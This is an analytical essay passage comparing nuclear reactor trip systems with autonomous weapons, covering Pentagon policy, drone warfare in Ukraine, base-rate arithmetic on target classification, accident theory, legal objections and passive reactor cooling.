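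CSIS wants the update to treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Under the current definitions, a drone is semi-autonomous if a person selects its target, even if that person took two seconds to accept a target suggested by software. The experiments on automation bias suggest that such approvals can involve very little human judgment.

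### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, to expand the use of drones and other robotic systems across the armed forces. He justified it by saying that the pace of war is changing faster than "the process to support it". Army Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) shows that he meant the process of military purchasing. Slow purchasing is a good reason to buy drones faster, but it doesn't show that a drone's operator is too slow to approve an attack.

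In December 2026 the Autonomous Warfare Command is still a plan. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command's first operations, and that the Pentagon intends to choose a commander for the president to nominate by 7 January. A small team called Project Agincourt is doing the preparatory work.

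Sources disagree about how much the plan depends on Congress. Vincent reports that a new command of this kind requires legislation. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create one under existing law, but that the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may require new legislation. Senators have proposed a similar robotics command in their defence bill, though Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that support looks uncertain.

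### Five reasons for autonomy

Officials often give several reasons for wanting autonomous weapons without distinguishing them. The reasons are easier to judge separately because each concerns a different problem and most of these problems can be solved without letting the weapon choose its targets.

| Reason | Problem | Possible alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Short deadlines | A person can't decide in time | None, if nobody can extend the deadline |
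| Jammed communications | A person can't reach the weapon | A link that resists jamming |
| Too few operators | People can't control every weapon at once | More operators, or fewer attacks at once |
| Risk to soldiers | People are within the enemy's reach | Remote control |
| Fear of a faster opponent | The enemy may gain an advantage | Depends on what the opponent does |

Only short deadlines support the speed argument.

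Small attack drones in Ukraine show how jamming differs from a lack of time. The pilot steers by live video. As the drone dives towards a truck, hills and buildings can block the signal and nearby jammers can drown it out, so pilots often lose control in the last few hundred metres. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks the truck on the screen while the link still works, and software on the drone then follows that part of the image and steers into the truck. At 25 metres per second, the last 500 metres take 20 seconds, so a skilled pilot with a working link would have plenty of time to steer.

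In 2025 Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated that autonomous guidance raises a drone's chance of hitting its target from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit needs fewer than two drones per hit on average, down from about seven. Such estimates are rough, but they explain why soldiers want the technology.

A drone with terminal guidance is semi-autonomous under the directive, because a person chose the truck. The pilot loses only the chance to call off the attack in the last 20 seconds, for example if an ambulance pulls up. If the drone lost sight of the truck and picked another vehicle, it would be autonomous. The 2012 directive required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms be unable to pick new targets after losing communications. The 2023 edition omits this requirement, though a drone designed to pick new targets would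 normally need the senior review.

Both sides in Ukraine also use drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which jammers can't affect. The pilot stays in control all the way to the target, but the cable limits the drone's range and can snag. A drone far behind enemy lines may have to attack autonomously or not at all. American planners worry about this in the Pacific. According to Newsmax's *New Unit to Speed Pentagon's AI Weapons Effort* (2025), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, a Pentagon analysis found that many of the department's new drones would be vulnerable if an enemy jammed GPS and communications.

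A shortage of operators creates a queue, which may or may not run past a deadline. Suppose five operators each need two minutes to approve a target, and 100 drones have each found one. The operators will finish in 40 minutes. If the drones can stay in the air for an hour, they don't need more authority. If they have only 30 minutes of fuel, two more operators would solve the problem. Autonomy might still be cheaper, but the argument for it would then be about labour costs.

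Drones reduce the risk to pilots and aircrews because nobody is on board. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* describes this benefit in Ukraine. Remote control already provides most of this protection, so the risk to soldiers becomes a reason for autonomy mainly when jamming makes remote control impossible and the alternative is to send people.

Fear of a faster opponent is the reason closest to the speed argument, and the targeting doctrine mentions both in one sentence. If an enemy's machines attack within seconds, the defenders have a short deadline and the argument applies to their defences. It doesn't follow that their own attacks must be equally fast. An army might gain a military advantage from striking first or more often, but that is different from a case where waiting for a person makes harm unavoidable. The rivals also partly create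 the deadline themselves, since each side's faster weapons leave the other less time.

### Arkin's argument

In the 2010 article in which he discusses the *Vincennes*, Ronald Arkin makes a case for autonomy that doesn't depend on speed. He argues that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do without being perfect, because people aren't perfect either.

His argument starts with how people behave in combat. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, about 10 percent of soldiers and marines admitted mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. Fewer than half agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect. A robot doesn't feel anger or fear, and it has no friends to avenge. It might combine information from more sensors than a soldier could follow, and it could report crimes that a soldier might cover up.

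Most importantly, a robot doesn't have to protect itself. A soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at an approaching car because waiting could be fatal. A robot could wait until the driver's intention was clear, at the risk of losing a machine. So one of the best arguments for autonomous weapons is that they can wait longer before firing. The crew that shot down the British Tornado believed they were defending themselves, and a battery with nobody nearby could have held fire for longer.

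Arkin also proposed an "ethical governor", which checks each planned attack against rules from the law of war and blocks any that break them. He expected such robots to work alongside soldiers in narrow missions, such as clearing buildings. He has supported a moratorium on them until they meet the required standard.

Defenders of autonomy can add that a commander without an autonomous weapon may use unguided artillery, which can't recognise anything after launch, rather than the calm, well-informed soldier critics often compare the machine with. Even a mediocre autonomous weapon could kill fewer civilians than the artillery. In that case, refusing to use it would lead to more deaths, just as refusing automatic braking would.

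This is a serious argument, but the survey is evidence about soldiers, not about how well machines perform. A governor can protect only the civilians that the weapon recognises as civilians. If the weapon's sensors mistake a farmer with a shovel for a fighter with a rifle, the governor may apply the right rule and still approve the attack.

Arkin's governor doesn't require removing the person either. The weapon could be built to fire only if both the soldier and the governor approved the target, like a reactor system that acts only when both of its channels signal. If each wrongly approved one harmless target in 100, and their mistakes were independent, both would approve only one in 10,000. The weapon would miss more real targets, but a force can often accept that when it is attacking. Requiring both approvals wouldn't work under a short deadline, but most of Arkin's reasons apply just as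 well when there is time for both.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The machines' reliability became a public issue in early 2026, when the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, an AI company whose models it used on classified networks. Anthropic refused to let its models power fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology wasn't yet reliable enough, but accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. According to NDTV, the company also insisted that humans should make the final decision to use force. Models could eventually become reliable enough, but that wouldn't settle whether a human should make that decision.

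The Pentagon wanted to be able to use the models for any lawful purpose. It mostly argued in public that a supplier shouldn't decide how the armed forces use a product, which isn't a claim about reliability or speed. The June memorandum takes the same position without naming Anthropic, requiring that no company be able to block or disable an AI system on which American forces depend.

Speed did come up in one exchange. The Washington Post reported in February that a Pentagon official had asked Amodei about using Anthropic's model to help stop a nuclear missile heading for the United States. The two sides gave conflicting accounts of his answer, but Anthropic said it had already agreed to let the military use its models for missile defence. If so, they disagreed least about this use, for which the speed argument is strongest.

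There is little public evidence on how reliable these weapons are. Newsmax reports that in field exercises with the Pentagon's new drones before September 2025, software frequently failed to identify targets. AI has improved a great deal since then, but a commander can't infer from a better general model how often a particular weapon will misidentify a bus as a launcher.

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten military AI projects, including some that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten had identified risks in operational use, and four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Some projects were at an early stage, so these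 gaps may close. Three officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.

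## Where the comparison between plants and weapons is contested

Monitoring a weapon after deployment would show how often it makes mistakes, but critics' objections to comparing it with a reactor trip go beyond the error rate. A weapon's mistakes can be irreversible, an enemy tries to cause them, and they usually harm people who had no part in switching it on. Critics also raise legal and moral objections, some of which would remain even if the weapons became very accurate.

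### An attack has no safe state to return to

Staff can restart a reactor after investigating a needless trip, but nobody can reverse a needless shot that kills someone. This difference matters most when the machine cannot determine what is happening. A reactor designer can use one response for most kinds of doubt, which is to drop the control rods and shut the reactor down. A ship's crew has no comparable default, because firing and holding fire can both kill people.

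Defenders of automatic weapons stress the danger of holding fire. The *Stark* lost 37 sailors while its gun was on standby. Paul Scharre, who wrote the 2016 CNAS report, describes a similar problem for a drone that loses contact with its controllers. A "fail-safe" drone attacks only targets that people approved beforehand and never uses lethal force to defend itself. A "fail-dangerous" drone may also shoot back in self-defence, and a "fail-deadly" one may attack new targets that it finds. Scharre concedes that the fail-deadly setting could sometimes pose less overall risk to friendly forces.

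This reply is much stronger for defence than for attack, because a drone hunting for targets has something close to a safe state. It can hold fire and fly home, though the target may escape.

Scharre gives an example from the Kosovo war. On 17 April 1999, the crew of an American F-15E was steering a guided weapon towards the reported position of a Serbian radar, using a camera in the weapon's nose. Twelve seconds before impact, what looked like a church steeple began to appear in the picture. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The recording later showed a church and no identifiable radar.

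A machine that recognised the steeple and diverted the weapon by itself would be a close military counterpart to a reactor trip, because it would act fast and a mistake would usually do little harm. The speed argument is therefore stronger for letting machines call off attacks than for letting them start attacks.

### An enemy can deceive the machine

Scharre writes that military systems differ from nuclear plants "in one crucial way": they face an adversary. He slightly overstates the contrast, since nuclear plants also have guards and computer security against saboteurs. But engineers can calculate a pressure setpoint from the physics of a broken pipe, which, unlike an adversary, won't adapt to the setpoint they choose.

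Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*, by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, lists ways an enemy could interfere with these weapons, including jamming, false GPS signals and decoys. Researchers have misled the software of self-driving cars by adding a few marks to a road sign. Sharkey worries that a similar trick could make a weapon mistake a hot dog stand for a tank.

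People are already adapting to such weapons. In the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, residents hang slanted plastic sheets over gas tanks so that the software on Russian drones won't recognise the shape, according to the Slovenian news report *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*. This deception protects civilians, but an army that knows which shapes a weapon is programmed to recognise could also use them to draw fire onto the wrong place.

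The two fields also differ on predictability. Reactor engineers want a protection system to behave as predictably as possible. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, points out that a commander may not want the same from a weapon, because the enemy could exploit predictable behavior.

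Testing gives only limited assurance. If a weapon identifies 3,000 test targets without a mistake, we can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about 1 in 1,000, provided that combat resembles the test. An enemy has good reason to make combat different. Conditions can also change without any deception, as when a bus full of civilians drives into an area where the weapon is allowed to attack any unidentified vehicle.

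The comparison is easier to defend if the weapon's targets are narrowly defined. A missile can manoeuvre or release decoys, but it still has to fly at the ship to hit it. Laurent Gisel, head of the arms unit at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), accepts a version of this argument. In AFP's *Robots tueurs* (2026), he says that automatic missile defence on the high seas poses limited risks to civilians because the missiles have an identifiable signature. He is much more worried about weapons that search for targets, such as loitering munitions that look for a radar and dive onto it, because the radar may be on a site civilians also use.

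Limiting a weapon to narrow targets works when the enemy can't attack without showing the feature the weapon detects. That is roughly true of a missile. But carrying a rifle doesn't reliably identify a fighter, because a fighter can put his down and remain a fighter, and a farmer can carry one to guard his sheep.

### Measuring a pressure is easier than classifying a person

A pressure gauge may read 3 bar too high, but engineers agree on what it measures and why low pressure is dangerous. A weapon with a camera has to classify images. It can classify an image wrongly, or classify it correctly and still attack something it shouldn't.

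A Russian drone killed three civilians near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* relays a *New York Times* report on the findings of Ukrainian officials and experts who examined the wreckage. Operators had sent the drone towards the station, but its software, which developers had reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks, selected the target on the final stretch. The drone failed to get around a building and exploded nearby.

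Nothing in this account suggests that the software misidentified the tanks. But whether anyone was entitled to attack them depends on facts that a camera can't record, such as who used the fuel.

Developers typically train such drones on broad categories such as "military truck" or "person", according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. The developers argue that the drones can be more precise than a remote pilot. That may well be true, but precision doesn't help to decide which person to hit.

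Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* replies that image recognition is improving quickly, and that if a phone app can describe people and their clothes to a blind user, a military version could recognise a tank and the uniformed infantry around it. This argument is reasonable when regular armies fight in open country, but weak in a town where fighters dress like civilians.

### How sure the machine has to be

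The table shows how much these differences matter by giving the expected-loss threshold for four decisions. The threshold is the probability of danger above which acting has a lower expected loss than holding back.

| Decision | Loss from acting wrongly | Loss from failing to act | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip a reactor | $1 million in lost electricity | $1 billion clean-up | 0.1% |
| Fire at an object approaching a ship | 2 crew of a friendly jet | 37 sailors | 5% |
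| Shoot a person who seems about to kill a soldier | 1 civilian | 1 soldier | 50% |
| Shoot a person who may be a fighter but is threatening nobody | 1 civilian | 0.1 later deaths on average | 91% |

The clean-up figure is the one CNAS gives for Three Mile Island, the 37 sailors are those killed on the *Stark*, and the other losses are assumptions. If the object might be an airliner carrying 300 people instead of a jet, the threshold in the second row is 89 percent, as before.

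A machine that seems very accurate can fall short of these thresholds when real targets are rare. Suppose a classifier is 99 percent accurate on both fighters and civilians, and it screens 10,000 people, 100 of whom are fighters. It flags 99 of the fighters. It also wrongly flags 1 percent of the 9,900 civilians, which is another 99 people, so half of its alarms are wrong.

An alarm with a 50 percent chance of being right would easily justify tripping a reactor, but a weapon that fires at everyone it flags, and is right half the time about the people it flags, kills one civilian for every fighter. The next table shows how the share of wrong alarms depends on how common fighters are, and how that share changes if the classifier becomes 99.9 percent accurate on civilians while staying at 99 percent on fighters.

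| Share of people who are fighters | Wrong alarms at 99% accuracy on civilians | Wrong alarms at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 50% |

A test on equal numbers of fighters and civilians would correspond to the top row. If an army then used the weapon in a town that matched the bottom row, most of its alarms would be wrong, even though the software had not changed.

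The same arithmetic applies to a human sentry, who with 95 percent accuracy would be wrong in 84 percent of alarms in the 1-in-100 case. But a sentry can shout a warning or keep watching before deciding whether to shoot. A machine could also check again if it had time. A second check with the same 99 percent accuracy would leave about 98 fighters and one civilian flagged if its errors were independent of the first check's. Its errors often won't be independent, because a shovel that looks like a rifle in one image will probably look like one in the next.

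Stanislav Petrov used this kind of background knowledge on 26 September 1983, when he was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre. The computer reported five American nuclear missiles. Petrov thought a real first strike would involve many more, so he reported a false alarm. He was right. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missile launches. Sharkey says an autonomous system would have decided to fire. But Petrov's job was to report a launch, and others would decide how to respond. A designer could also have programmed a rule about very small attacks, but would have had to think of it beforehand.

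### What the arithmetic leaves out

The threshold is based on the assumption that killing a civilian is no worse than failing to prevent a death. Many people reject this assumption, and it conflicts with the law of war. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States hasn't ratified, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. The calculation also gives no weight to the fighter's own life and leaves out alternatives such as capture.

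It also assumes that somebody knows the probability, and a classifier's stated confidence may be a poor substitute. Scharre cites a 2015 experiment in which image-recognition software reported more than 99.6 percent confidence that patterns resembling static were animals or other objects. Such software has improved much since then, but a weapon's developers would still have to show that its confidence matched its accuracy where an army used it.

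### Who bears the cost of a false alarm

When a reactor trips needlessly, the company that runs it loses money, so it has its own reasons to prevent spurious trips, while the regulator presses it to prevent missed ones. For a weapon, the incentives are usually reversed. The crew may die if it misses a missile, but a false alarm may kill strangers. If a crew gave the life of each of 300 airline passengers a tenth of the weight it gave each of its own, the threshold for firing would fall from 89 percent to 45 percent.

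Armed forces have reasons to care about false alarms, which can lead them to hit their own aircraft, lose allies or face prosecution. These pressures are weaker when the potential victims are civilians in another country, who have much less influence over the rules. By contrast, commanders restricted the Patriot missile system within days of it shooting down friendly aircraft.

Makers of combat robots point out that their machines can protect soldiers. Mike LeBlanc, a co-founder of Foundation Future Industries, says in Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* that the highest purpose of such robots is to spare someone from kicking in a door without knowing who is behind it. This is a real benefit to the side that owns the robot. The people behind the door benefit only if commanders let the robot wait and look because it is expendable, as Arkin hopes, and they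 may be worse off if commanders send robots through more doors than they would send soldiers through.

Quillette defends autonomous weapons but considers arguments about risk the most substantial ones against them. It accepts that the weapons could tempt commanders into missions that shift risk onto civilians.

### Scharre's analysis of operational risk

Scharre measures this risk by a weapon's "damage potential", the harm it could do after it starts to fail and before a person can correct it. This depends on how dangerous the weapon's task is and how long the correction takes. For example, a faulty car does more damage in ten seconds than a faulty toaster does in a day.

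He compares four weapons that attack enemy radars. All of them could use the same sensor and software, but a flaw in that software would have very different consequences:

| Weapon | Who chooses the radar | How long it can search | Wrong targets before correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | A person | About 4.5 minutes of flight, near a known or likely radar | One |
| Drone that asks for approval (hypothetical) | A person | Hours, but it can't fire without approval | One |
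| Harpy, a loitering munition | The weapon | More than 2.5 hours over a wide area | One for each Harpy in the air |
| Fully autonomous drone (hypothetical) | The weapon | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

The damage grows further if an army has many copies of the same weapon. Suppose 1,000 soldiers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking a wrong target on a given day. On average, they make one mistake a day. If 1,000 drones instead share a flaw that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of making them all attack wrong targets, the average is the same, but all 1,000 mistakes happen together, about once every three years. Scharre thinks such a failure could cause mass casualties among friendly forces or an unintended escalation. Channels in a reactor can also fail together if they share a cause of failure.

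He explains such failures with normal accident theory, which the American sociologist Charles Perrow set out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow called a system complex if its parts can affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled if trouble spreads before anyone can step in. He argued that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident, however carefully people run it.

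Scharre's textbook case is Three Mile Island. In Perrow's account, moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and made it shut off two water pumps. Someone had left a valve closed in the backup supply, and a repair tag hid the light that would have revealed it. Then a relief valve stuck open. All this took 13 seconds, but the operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve.

The theory draws on nuclear accidents, and it suggests that a weapon can be dangerous because it resembles a plant too closely, with automatic actions that interact faster than people can understand them. Enemy systems add interactions that neither side can test. Sharkey gives the example of two booksellers on Amazon in 2011 whose pricing software reacted to each other's increases until an out-of-print book about flies cost more than $23 million.

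Share trading shows the same danger and a possible remedy. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 percent within minutes, and automated trading at least made the fall worse. Regulators have since pursued "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices drop too quickly. Nobody can impose such a pause on all sides in a war, as a stock exchange can on all traders. Scharre suggests a person who approves each attack can serve as a circuit breaker, because one mistake then doesn't automatically lead to the next.

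According to high reliability theory, a rival view, good organisations can run dangerous technology with very few accidents. UNIDIR gives air traffic control and aircraft carrier crews as examples. The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. In 1963 it began a strict safety programme called SUBSAFE, and in the next 40 years it lost one submarine, which the programme hadn't certified. Scharre doubts that many countries could apply such standards to all their autonomous weapons.

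Normal accident theory is better at explaining why accidents happen than at predicting how often. Anything with a small chance of failure will fail eventually, so an "inevitable" accident could happen next month or in 10,000 years. UNIDIR argues that backup systems can cause accidents by adding complexity and encouraging people to take risks. Some do, but the voting channels in a reactor show that backups can also prevent many failures.

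Even experts find it hard to estimate a failure rate. The physicist Richard Feynman found that people at NASA put the chance of losing a space shuttle anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with engineers giving the higher estimates. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. A rate that sounds low may also be too high for a system that is used heavily. If a weapon wrongly attacks in 1 of every 10,000 encounters with friendly forces, a million such encounters will produce about 100 wrong attacks.

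Scharre sees clear value in automatic defences against large missile attacks and doesn't conclude that armed forces should give them up. He is much less certain that fully autonomous weapons are needed in attack. He argues that using any autonomous weapon means accepting some failures, so the military need must be high.

### Legal and moral objections

In his report, Scharre assumes that people can use the weapons lawfully and examines only whether they are safe. The law of war adds requirements that a safety engineer wouldn't normally consider.

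**Distinction** requires attackers to tell fighters from civilians, and military targets from civilian property. Better accuracy helps a great deal, but a person's status can change after someone activates the weapon. Gisel points out that a fighter may surrender or be wounded before the weapon fires, and the law then forbids the attack. Software might learn to recognise raised hands, but a wounded man lying beside his rifle is harder to interpret.

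Proportionality forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Quillette suggests that a look-up table could solve much of this problem by matching the weapon to the target, such as a bullet for an infantryman. The table would avoid using a bomb where a bullet would do, but it wouldn't weigh civilian deaths against the military advantage. Destroying a bridge may bring a far greater advantage on the day an enemy column needs to cross it than a week later. Accuracy helps to predict the harm to civilians, but somebody still has to judge how much advantage the attack would bring.

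A commander can make that judgement before launch if the area is small and the situation is unlikely to change. A commander using HARM can consider whether a particular radar is close to houses, while one using Harpy has to judge the use of force against radars in the whole area.

**Responsibility** is a harder problem to solve with better technology. The Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously* (2026) summarises León Castellanos-Jankiewicz's argument that current proposals leave an accountability gap when a weapon has no link to its operator. One of his cases is an attack near Bakhmut, Ukraine, about two years earlier, in which a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants. A Ukrainian drone maker said of the method, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead".

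Quillette assigns responsibility to whoever approved the weapon's settings or commands the unit. The case of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, which a missile under human control shot down over Ukraine in 2014, offers some support. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men of murder for their part in deploying the missile, although none of them had pressed the button. (Quillette also says that an autonomous weapon could have identified the airliner electronically in 50 milliseconds. Perhaps so, but the *Vincennes* had the right civilian code and its crew fired anyway.)

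Blame is harder to assign when the commander did everything properly. Suppose the weapon passed realistic tests and the area seemed empty, but a rare error killed a family. A more reliable weapon makes such deaths rarer, but it also leaves less reason to call the commander reckless for using it, so it can be harder to blame anyone for the deaths that still occur.

Quillette argues that people who train weapons that learn from data are reckless if they can't explain the weapons' decisions. Taken seriously, this standard would rule out many modern image-recognition systems. UNIDIR has the opposite worry, that operators will become scapegoats for machines they couldn't reasonably understand.

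Under the main international nuclear liability conventions, a plant's operator must pay for nuclear damage even if it wasn't at fault. States could accept a similar duty to compensate victims of autonomous weapons. Victims would then receive money without having to prove who was at fault, though this wouldn't satisfy those who want someone held responsible for a death.

The objection based on dignity depends least on how accurate autonomous weapons are. Christof Heyns, then a UN special rapporteur, argued in 2013 that machines shouldn't have power over life and death because they lack "morality and mortality". The New Arab's *Guterres urges legally binding restrictions on 'killer robots' and autonomous weapons* quotes Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, making a similar claim in November 2026. Gisel says that such weapons reduce people to data. On this view, even a weapon that never mistook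 a civilian for a fighter would wrong the people it killed.

Defenders have two good replies. The first is that people made the decision when they set the machine's rules, and the machine only carries it out. The second is that the intuition depends on the example. Quillette cites polling by Michael Horowitz in which Americans became more willing to use autonomous weapons when this would protect American forces. Artillery also kills people whom nobody has considered individually, and most critics of autonomous weapons don't want to ban it.

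A critic can answer that artillery doesn't select people because they match a profile. Testing a weapon can't settle whether that difference is important enough, because that is a moral question. Saving enough civilian lives might still justify the weapon if dignity can be outweighed, but not if dignity is an absolute right.

The Austrian colonel Markus Reisner, whom the Slovenian report quotes, doubts that a machine will ever be capable of mercy. A human pilot may hesitate and let a soldier go even though the law permits the attack. A perfectly accurate weapon would kill that soldier, so accuracy can't replace this kind of restraint.

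The dignity objection barely applies to missile defence, because an incoming missile has nobody on board. It applies most strongly to attacks on people, where the safety case is also weakest. An attacker can usually choose when to fire, though a soldier caught in an ambush may have only seconds to respond. The table applies the four conditions of the speed argument to typical cases.

| Condition | Reactor trip | Defence against missiles | Attack on people |
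|---|---|---|---|
| A person has too little time to act reliably | Yes, for faults that develop within seconds or minutes | Yes for fast missiles and large salvos, but not always for a single slow missile | Usually not |
| The machine recognises the danger reliably | Usually, by measuring physical quantities | Usually over open sea, less so near friendly or civilian aircraft | Doubtful where fighters are rare or look like civilians |
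| Acting wrongly costs much less than failing to act | Yes, in most reactor states | Yes if only harmless objects are nearby, but not if an airliner might be | No, because a mistake may kill a civilian |
| Nobody can lengthen the deadline | Yes, once the fault has begun | Yes, once the missile is in the air | Usually not, because the attacker can wait |

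## Giving people more time instead of giving machines more authority

People often have some control over a deadline before the emergency starts, when they decide how much water a reactor will hold or where to keep their missiles. If they can add enough time then, a person may be able to make the decision instead of a machine.

### Reactors that can wait for days

After a trip, the fuel boils water away, so how long people have to restore cooling depends largely on how much water the plant holds. A tonne of water absorbs about 2.5 billion joules as it heats up and boils, so a reactor producing 50 megawatts of decay heat boils away a tonne every 50 seconds. At that rate, 40 tonnes last about half an hour and 400 tonnes more than five hours. The water lasts longer in practice because decay heat keeps falling.

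Three Mile Island's steam generators, which used the reactor's heat to turn water into steam, held unusually little water. When their water supply failed, they boiled dry in about two minutes. The larger steam generators in many other pressurised water reactors would have lasted half an hour or more.

The AP1000, a pressurised water reactor designed by Westinghouse, combines a lot of water with passive cooling, which works without pumps. If normal cooling fails, valves open and hot water from the reactor rises into a heat exchanger inside a large tank above the core. There it cools, becomes denser and sinks back to the core. After several hours the water in the tank begins to boil. The steam condenses on the inside of the steel vessel that surrounds the reactor, then runs back into the tank. Water from another tank on the roof flows down the outside of the vessel and evaporates, and a natural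 draught of air carries the vapour away.

Westinghouse says the reactor reaches a safe shutdown condition after 36 hours, when decay heat is about half a percent of full power. The coolant should be down to 420°F (216°C) by then, according to the *AP1000 Design Control Document*. The roof tank holds a little under 3,000 tonnes of water. If decay heat averages 0.7 percent of full power over three days, or about 24 megawatts, removing it by evaporation takes about 2,500 tonnes, so the tank lasts about three days before somebody has to refill it.

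According to the NRC's Fukushima task force, quoted in Oriani (2019), the AP1000 and the ESBWR, a boiling water design, can cool the core, containment and spent fuel for 72 hours without any operator action. That is 144 times as long as the British 30-minute rule requires, and about as long as workers at Fukushima Daini needed to start restoring their lost cooling.

Passive cooling doesn't entirely replace automatic protection. The control rods still have to drop within seconds, and Westinghouse's *AP1000® Nuclear Power Plant* mentions a few valves that must open automatically. Natural circulation also pushes water less forcefully than a pump does, so trapped gas or a partial blockage can affect the flow more. But after the first few automatic steps, the staff have days to work out what happened.

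### Small reactors that don't depend on an operator

American regulators are considering how much operators need to do at microreactors, which produce from a few kilowatts to several tens of megawatts. The NRC's *Proposed Part 57* lists two policy decisions from 2025, one in June on loading fuel and testing reactors in a factory, and one in November on licensing repeated copies of a design.

The NRC's 2026 rulemaking covers remote and autonomous operation. Part 53, an optional licensing framework, took effect on 29 April, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. The law firm Pillsbury says Part 53 allows some remote operation and smaller staffs. Two days later, the agency published a proposed rule for low-risk reactors, known as Part 57, in *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026).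 It would permit both remote and autonomous operation, which the agency calls "a paradigm shift". The final rule, which an executive order required by 23 November 2026, may differ in its details.

To qualify, a reactor would have to limit the dose that an accident could give anyone outside the restricted area to 1 rem (10 millisieverts), roughly the dose from an abdominal CT scan. Under the proposal, a plant is "operator-independent" if its design can stay within this limit without any action by operators. The owner of such a plant could train and examine its operators under a general licence, instead of having the NRC license each one.

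The operators would still need to be able to shut the reactor down immediately, and in an emergency they could still depart from the licence conditions to protect the public. The NRC allows such departures because it can't predict every situation a plant might face.

A microreactor could run without an operator's help because little harm would follow if nobody acted. This is almost the reverse of the speed argument, in which the machine is given authority because it can act faster. However, such a reactor may still be vulnerable to operators doing the wrong thing, as they did at Three Mile Island. The NRC asked the public how to decide whether a credible operator or maintenance error could push the dose above the limit. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power, says in *Part 57* that the rule's success depends partly on its assumptions about remote and autonomous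 operation.

Remote operation raises different problems because it still relies on people. In *Characterizing the Human Factors of Offsite Monitoring and Remote Operation*, Hughes Green, Morrow and colleagues point out that remote operators can't see or hear the plant directly and may confuse one reactor with another. Studies of remote air traffic control and shipping found that people struggled to manage several locations at once.

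Power Magazine reports that Part 57 could let one operator oversee a fleet of reactors. If a storm disturbed ten reactors and each needed 20 minutes of attention, the operator would reach the last one after three hours. That would be too late if each reactor needed help within half an hour, but harmless if each could cool itself for three days.

### Deadlines that competitors create

Designers can give a nuclear plant's operators more time by adding cooling water, but an army's deadline depends partly on how fast the enemy acts, and the enemy may be speeding up to keep pace with the army. Suppose two rivals each need ten minutes to respond to an attack, and they take turns building systems that respond in half the other's time. After six turns, the faster side responds in about nine seconds. Each step looked like a reasonable reply to the last, but neither side decided that nine seconds was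 enough time.

The Pentagon's 2026 targeting doctrine cites adversaries' advances in AI as a reason for more autonomy. Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, describes Chinese military thinkers who expect a battlefield "singularity", when people can no longer keep up with the pace of combat. If both countries plan for that point, they may help bring it about.

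Fast systems can also escalate against each other. Suppose one side's software responds to each attack with 20 percent more force than it received, while the other's responds with 10 percent less. One full exchange multiplies the force by 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, so the fighting grows by 8 percent each time and doubles after about nine exchanges, even though one side always tries to de-escalate. If an exchange takes a day, leaders have more than a week to notice and change the rules before the fighting doubles. If it takes a second, they have about nine seconds, which is too little time to understand even the first report.

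Real systems would also misclassify each other's actions. A patrol drone's radar might lock on to a ship as a precaution. The ship's software could classify this as preparation for an attack and jam the drone. The drone's software might then classify the jamming as the start of an attack and fire. Each rule is sensible by itself, but neither designer could test theirs against the other's secret software.

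There is little direct evidence about how often this would happen. In a war game that Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation described in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. One exercise with imagined weapons shows only that the problem is plausible. Financial markets have much better data because exchanges record every trade.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

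American regulators reconstructed the crash in a report that September. At 2:32 pm, a large investment fund started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The fund set the program to sell at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

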